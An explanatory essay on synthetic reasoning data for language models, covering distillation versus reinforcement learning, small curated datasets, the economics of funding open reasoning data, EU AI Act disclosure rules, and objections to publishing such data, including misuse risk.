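Models trained only to imitate a teacher model usually perform worse than the teacher. After fine-tuning on CHIMERA's solutions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 79.8 on the 2025 AIME, while the teacher that wrote the solutions scored 92.3. On a harder contest, the scores were 63.1 and 83.9. These gaps don't prove that imitation limits how well a model can perform, because the teacher also has nearly 60 times as many parameters.

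The damage from R1's older traces is better evidence. R1 scored 79.8 on the 2024 AIME, while the student, a small Qwen model, had already scored 81.6, so it had little to gain from copying R1. Training on DeepMath-103K, whose solutions also came from R1, cut the student's score to 60.1. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, since the student could already solve about 88 percent of them. But training on new solutions to a sample of the OpenThoughts questions raised the student's score, which suggests that the old traces did more of the harm than the problems did.

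Rewriting is partly an exception, because the original documents contain information that the rewriting model may lack. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture in which SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, had rewritten 32 percent of the text. The new model predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 collections, with a tenth of the training compute. It remained well behind on code, where SmolLM2 had learned from better data. This exception doesn't help much with worked solutions, because a new solution to a mathematics problem usually has no human-written original to draw on.

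Reinforcement learning can take a model past its teacher because the reward comes from a verifier. For example, after preference tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored about the same as Qwen on the 2025 AIME, and reinforcement learning then put it 7 points ahead. The method for generating integrals described earlier is further evidence, since a small model improved greatly by training on problems it wrote itself.

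The gains from reinforcement learning depend on what the model can already do. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) compares 256 answers that models with 1.5 billion parameters gave to each contest problem. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of different wrong approaches, while imitation increased the number of different right ones. This fits the earlier calculation that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. A strong teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never find by trial and error.

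For a weak starting model, imitation can therefore be the better choice. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes training on R1's answers to only 920 old AIME problems, including the roughly 15 percent of answers that were wrong, and argues that this can beat reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model.

Imitation also takes much less computing time than reinforcement learning. For CHIMERA, fine-tuning took about 13 hours on eight GPUs, while reinforcement learning took about seven days and added at most 2.6 points on any of the seven benchmarks. Open developers can train models that outperform their teacher models, but they need a lot of computing and a supply of problems at the right difficulty.

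### Are a thousand examples enough?

Some researchers argue that a model needs very little reasoning data after pretraining. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 817 examples. It scored 57.1 percent on the AIME and 94.8 percent on MATH, compared with 6.5 and 59.2 percent for earlier models fine-tuned on about 100 times as much data. Another 2025 project, s1, used about 1,000 examples chosen for difficulty, variety and long reasoning.

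Models with only 4 billion parameters now score higher on the AIME, but the small amount of data still needs explaining. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and that the examples only showed it how to use that knowledge in long, careful reasoning. This prior knowledge is *D*ₗ in the formula from Qin and colleagues. To illustrate how much a model can learn beforehand, Ye and colleagues say that Meta used 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning data for Llama 3, which is ten times the size of MegaMath.

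A small public dataset can thus depend on a very large private one. LIMO's starting model came from Alibaba, which hasn't released its pretraining data. The MATH result should also be read with caution, because a related Qwen2.5 model could complete many of that benchmark's questions from memory. Ye and colleagues selected the 817 problems from tens of millions of candidates, using several strong models to discard the easy ones.

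In *More Data or Better Data?*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well such datasets work for training other models. They trained small models on a standard mixture of mathematics and code, then replaced 20 percent of it with the dataset they were testing. The table gives the change in the MATH score for some of those datasets.

| Dataset added | Contents | Change in MATH score |
|---|---|---|
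| OpenR1-Math-220K | About 225,000 problems with long solutions | +9.0 |
| NaturalReasoning-QwQ | Existing questions with new answers from QwQ-32B | +1.9 |
| Math-Cosmo | Textbook material that a model rewrote and explained | +1.7 |
| OpenCoder's mathematical web pages | Filtered web text | −0.1 |
| LIMO | 817 selected examples | −0.3 |
| s1K | About 1,000 selected examples | −0.7 |
| IndustryCorpus2 (mathematics) | Filtered web text | −3.7 |

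LIMO and s1K made almost no difference here, while the much larger OpenR1 set helped a lot. That supports the view that a thousand examples work only when the starting model already knows enough. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the model used for OpenR1 had more room to improve. It scored only about 43 on MATH without the new data, while the models used for LIMO and s1K scored about 55. OpenR1 also lowered both coding scores by about 3 points.

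CHIMERA falls between these extremes. It is about 11 times the size of LIMO, and its starting model had already had extensive reasoning training. Its problems were hard for that model, which solved only 37.5 percent of them. Zhu and colleagues compared CHIMERA's problems with an equal number from OpenThoughts, using the same model to write solutions for both sets. Training on CHIMERA's problems led to scores 2.5 points higher on average. Small, difficult sets can evidently improve a strong model, but a project that trains its own model from scratch still needs large amounts of mathematical text first.

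### Closed developers can use the same methods

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can also generate synthetic data, and they have stronger models for doing so. They reveal little about how they make it, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. But they can start using a new model months before the public can, as Anthropic reportedly could with Mythos Preview.

CHIMERA used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write its problems but needed an open-weight model to write the solutions, because OpenAI hides GPT-5's full reasoning. Open projects therefore can't train on that reasoning directly, as OpenAI can. OpenAI's terms may also prevent other developers from using GPT-5 to write training problems for a competing model.

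More computing makes synthetic data more worthwhile as well. Let *N* be the number of parameters in the model being trained, *N*ᵣ the number in the rewriting model, *D* the number of training tokens and *R* the share that are rewrites. Roberts and colleagues estimate the total computing cost as

*C* = 6*ND* + 4*N*ᵣ*RD*

The first term is the compute used for training, and the second is the compute used for rewriting. Rewriting all the text adds two-thirds to the training compute if the two models are the same size, but only about 5 percent if a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrites it for a 22-billion-parameter one. When human-written text was plentiful, the best share of rewrites for general web text rose from under 10 percent at the smallest budget to 32 percent at a budget about 3,300 times as large.

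Diminishing returns narrow the gap as both sides train on more synthetic data. Qin and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion synthetic tokens would lead one trained on 10 billion by 5.4 points. Increasing both amounts fivefold would cut the lead to 2.8 points. This could help explain why open-weight models have nearly caught up in contest mathematics, where scores are close to the maximum.

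Synthetic data can make open models much better without bringing them closer to the leading models, because those are improving with it too. Closed developers can also use their advantage on harder tasks, especially agent work, where there is more left to gain. Public synthetic datasets have grown enormously since R1 came out in January 2025, but measurements still conflict on whether the overall lag has shrunk.

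## Who could supply reasoning data as a public good?

Models can now write many kinds of training problems cheaply, but somebody still has to pay for data they can't write well, such as realistic office tasks and research-level mathematics with trustworthy checks. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible. He thinks this can be solved, but only with a lot of funding and commitment.

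### Why a shared dataset is hard to fund

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and its supplier can't stop anyone from using it. A published dataset fits this definition, since any number of teams can train on the same file.

Suppose a set of expert-written tasks costs $5 million to make and is worth $2 million to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $20 million, but none of them will spend $5 million to gain $2 million. If the cost is *c* and the values to the *n* developers are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the dataset is worth making whenever

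*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ > *c*

A developer acting alone makes the data only if its value to that developer, *v*, is greater than the cost, *c*. The ten developers could contribute $500,000 each, but each would do better if the other nine paid.

A rich lab may value the tasks at more than $5 million and buy them, but it has little reason to share them with rivals. A vendor can spread the cost over several labs, but only by withholding the tasks from anyone who hasn't paid.

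Volunteers built many of the older public collections. Hall counts Project Gutenberg, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange among the deliberate attempts to create a digital commons. Their contributors were producing text for people to read. Volunteers have much less reason to make a simulated invoice dispute with a hidden test, because hardly anyone except a model developer wants one.

### Companies with something else to sell

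Free training data helps NVIDIA sell chips. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists companies with this kind of motive among the supporters of open models. These companies want to "commoditize their complements", which means lowering the price of whatever people use with their own product.

NVIDIA has released more reasoning data than any other company. Its August 2025 pretraining release contained 6.6 trillion tokens, including Nemotron-CC-Math, under the company's own licence. A post-training set from the same summer has about 25.7 million examples, with answers generated by Chinese open-weight models, under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. NVIDIA added another 3 trillion tokens that December, along with data for reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that the company releases a good amount, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

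Reflection AI, an American start-up, has been less generous with data. On 16 October 2026 it released the weights of Beam, its first large language model, which has about 500 billion parameters. In *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, Deutscher (2026) lists code templates for fine-tuning, tools for measuring how customisation changes the model's abilities and safeguards, and software for running it efficiently, but no training data. The templates and tools help customers adapt Beam with their own examples, but they don't help anyone build a similar model.

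### Non-profits and universities

Three non-commercial groups publish most of what they train on. The table compares their reasoning data with that of the two companies.

| Supplier | Reasoning data released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Mathematical web text, worked solutions, proofs, material for reinforcement learning | Own licence for pretraining text, Creative Commons for much of the rest |
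| Reflection AI | None reported with Beam | Not applicable |
| Ai2 | All training stages of Olmo 3, search environments for DR Tulu 2 | Open Data Commons Attribution (ODC-By) for the main Olmo sets |
| LLM360 | MegaMath, data for K2-V2, and Guru, a set of 92,000 checkable tasks in six fields | ODC-By for MegaMath |
| Marin | Data, code and experiment records for its models | Varies with the source |

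The government-backed Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi supplied the largest public mathematical corpus described earlier, through its open-model project LLM360.

Marin also publishes its failures. For its newest model, Snowball, Feuer describes a public map of more than 100 post-trained versions, each with its own data, code and design decisions. The released version descends from 14 of them, and most versions got worse on at least some tests. A company would normally keep such a record private, although it could help other teams avoid the same mistakes. Snowball is also the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford. One of them, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, trained it to correct its own mistakes.

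The licences on these collections cover less than they seem to. ODC-By lets anyone use and redistribute a collection if they give credit, but it doesn't settle the copyright in each page inside. The Open Source Initiative's *Building Public Data for LLMs* therefore classes Dolma (Ai2's pretraining collection), FineWeb-Edu and several other well-known collections as proprietary.

Open datasets can be stricter about licensing. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents 8 terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or openly licensed. Such a collection takes a lot of work, and the paper describes consulting legal experts to decide which licences were open enough. According to the Open Source Initiative, software can't do much of the sorting, partly because web pages often show their licence as a picture. Strict licensing rules exclude less mathematics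 than one might expect, since the Initiative counts Stack Exchange as permissively licensed, and most of the questions in the DeepMath-103K dataset came from Stack Exchange's mathematics forum.

Newly commissioned tasks avoid the problem altogether, but they are what non-profits can least afford.

### Government money

The largest public grant in this field went to Ai2. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) contributed $75 million to its OMAI project, which is to build fully open models for American scientists. NVIDIA contributed another $77 million, for a combined award of $152 million (Ai2, 2025), but its share consists of technology, resources and expertise, according to CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*. The award covers five years and has to pay for whole models, so reasoning data can get only part of it.

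A grant of this size hasn't made Ai2 secure. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. Its board chair, Bill Hilf, told the news site GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that the board has to weigh whether donations are best spent on trying to keep pace. GeekWire reported that Microsoft then hired Farhadi and several colleagues, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had helped lead Olmo. Hilf said that existing commitments were unaffected and that the programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded.

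Ai2 has kept publishing, mostly at a smaller scale. In late November it began a week of four releases with Olmicro, a suite of models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters for studying how abilities develop during training. Hilf's argument about the cost of training very large models applies less to making data. A non-profit can make data without a giant cluster, and larger organisations can then use it.

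In Britain, the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) chose Open Athena, Marin's developer, as a partner in September. Open Athena (2026) says its engineers will work with ARIA-funded teams on open scientific models, datasets and benchmarks in fields such as climate, plant genetics and materials, but does not say how much money is involved. Some of that work could produce reasoning data, though its purpose is to solve the scientists' own problems.

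European programmes have mainly paid for general text and for models that handle European languages. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, has a budget of €37.4 million over three years, a little over half of it from the EU. This work does little to relieve the shortage of reasoning data, because Finnish or Portuguese web pages, though useful, contain few hard problems with checkable answers.

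Political support for open AI also tends to focus on models. In September 2026, the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* backed calls for the United States to develop more open models. A government could answer those calls by paying for open weights without reducing the data shortage.

### Philanthropy

The AI for Math Fund is the clearest attempt to pay for reasoning data as a public good. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, runs it with money from XTX Markets, a London trading firm. The fund supports work that would help the whole field but that no single academic or industry lab is likely to do. In March, Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced another $13.5 million, which brought the total to $31.5 million.

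The first $18 million supported 29 projects. Renaissance Philanthropy lists dataset development among their main topics, although most of the titles concern proof software and methods. One grant went to Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London for a two-year project to build a substantial public dataset of formal statements from recent journal papers (Jasutan, *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*). The project aims to fill a gap, since public sets of formal proofs contain little at graduate level. The statements would be useful even without proofs, because a model can try to prove them and a proof checker can score the attempts.

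A second grant supports MIT researchers who are connecting the L-Functions and Modular Forms Database, a large public database of number theory, to Mathlib, according to MIT News. XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, separately gave $10 million in 2025 to the Mathlib Initiative and a related Lean project. The Initiative hires professional reviewers because volunteers can't check contributions fast enough.

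The terms of Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* suit open developers. Grantees must make all code, datasets and research outputs open-access. Main grants range from $100,000 to $1 million, and seed grants of up to $100,000 can pay for datasets and benchmarks.

Formal mathematics is an unusually good cause for a donor because Lean's kernel checks the proofs, mathematicians want the library for their own use, and a theorem stays true. Agent tasks have none of these advantages and no comparable fund. Lambert, who now heads Trillium Labs, a new non-profit for post-training research, wrote in November that it isn't clear who will pay for the next generations of open models.

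### How far would the money go?

The table sets the grants beside commercial spending. Annual figures are simple averages, and the last row is an estimate by Hovde from 2025.

| Money | Total | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Math Fund | $31.5 million | Two rounds, 2025 and 2026 | about $16 million |
| OMAI (NSF and NVIDIA) | $152 million | Five years | about $30 million |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million | Three years | about €12 million |
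| Mercor's sales to model developers | about $560 million | First half of 2026 | about $1.1 billion |
| One leading lab's data annotation | – | – | about $1 billion |

Mercor's sales to model developers add up to the size of the whole AI for Math Fund about every ten days. Public funders can't spend as much as the leading labs, and most of the money in the first three rows pays for models, software and staff.

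They could afford one good dataset, though. At the reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, 10,000 expert-made agent tasks, about five times as many as Mercor used in its Qwen3.5 experiment, would cost $2 million to $20 million. The American company Arcee AI spent roughly $20 million on an entire open model with 400 billion parameters, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). To spend that much on tasks, a funder would have to decide that they were worth as much as another model, which they probably are if dozens of teams would train on them.

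Training on the tasks and maintaining them also cost money. One vendor estimates that labs spend $2,400 on computing per task, so a full training run on 10,000 tasks would cost $24 million. Most universities couldn't pay that, so a public dataset would need to come with public computing time or include a smaller selection that works on a modest budget. The fund would also have to pay for repairing broken tests and replacing tasks that have become too easy, or the dataset would be out of date within a year or two.

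### Disclosure as a cheaper remedy

Governments can also make companies describe their data. This costs far less than buying data, and it gives outsiders far less.

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers have to cover every stage from pretraining to post-training and report the following:

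- the amount of data in broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text
- the names of large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3 percent of the public data of that type
- the most heavily used websites, normally the top 10 percent by volume
- whether they licensed private data or used their customers' data
- whether they used synthetic data, and which commercially available models wrote it

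Open developers could learn something useful from the last item, because it should reveal distillation from another company's model. Otherwise the template is more useful to copyright holders than to people who want to reproduce a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning datasets are tiny compared with pretraining text, so a public one can easily fall below the 3 percent threshold. Even a collection with the same share as Olmo 3's mathematical web pages, which make up 2.6 percent of its pretraining data, would fall just short. A lab that has spent $1 billion on private environments would only have to describe them in general terms. The Act doesn't require anyone to release the data itself, and it directs regulators to respect trade secrets.

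Developers of open models must also publish the summary and a copyright policy. The Act waives most of the technical documentation for models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights and architecture, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Publishing the summary takes little extra work for an open-data project such as Olmo, which has already published much more. For companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release weights but withhold data, the summary may be the only official account of what they trained on.

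The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't appear to have fined anyone over a training summary so far. Under the Act's preamble, the regulator checks that a provider has published a summary but doesn't examine the training data work by work.

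A company can describe its data truthfully in general categories and still reveal almost nothing. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a statement from Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, about the data behind its services. The statement, which seems to have been written for a Californian disclosure law rather than the European one, lists public-domain content, content that may be under copyright, and the open internet, and then adds, "Certain datasets were also obtained from third parties." That could mean one free download or thousands of commissioned tasks.

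The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI sets a better standard. It requires enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including where to get every dataset that is public or for sale. A law with the same requirement would let open developers find the best suppliers, though they would still have to pay them. Companies would strongly oppose it, since several labs left Scale AI to stop a competitor from learning what data they wanted.

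### Objections to publishing

Public data can spoil benchmarks. A problem can't serve as a fair test again once it is released, and models trained on tasks that closely resemble a test may score well without being better at the underlying work. Filters catch most copies, but they can't remove a general resemblance. Publishers can help by keeping part of each dataset back for testing, and testers can write new questions after the release. Keeping training data private doesn't solve the problem, since outsiders can't check it for test questions. On balance, this favors careful publication.

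The leading labs would also get the data for free. They might even benefit more from it because they have more computing power, and they would not have to give anything back without a licence that required it. A share-alike licence requires people to release adapted versions on the same terms, but no court has clearly settled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data. A closed lab could also choose not to use the dataset.

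If the aim is to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, the case for paying for public data is weaker because those companies can use it for free too. But they probably gain less than others, since they already have similar or better data. The public terminal tasks in TMax, for instance, helped small models much more than a larger one. If the aim is to let universities and small companies study and build capable models, the large companies' use of the data takes nothing away from them.

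The most serious objection to publishing reasoning data is that people could misuse it. Mathematics problems and tax spreadsheets pose little risk, but environments that reward breaking into computers, or worked solutions for handling dangerous viruses, would let anyone with enough computing power train a model in those skills. A publisher can't recall a dataset after releasing it, and the safeguards in a finished model don't restrict someone who trains a new one.

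Leaving such material out works to some extent. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and their other abilities didn't decline. However, they could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt. A developer who controls the data can therefore build in a protection that is hard to remove, as long as the missing text is hard to get in large amounts.

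Hacking is harder to separate from legitimate software work, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. A public collection of software repairs will therefore spread some of that skill whatever its publisher leaves out. Genetics databases give sensitive records only to approved researchers, and a public funder could restrict the riskiest environments in the same way. However, projects that publish all their training data could then no longer use them.
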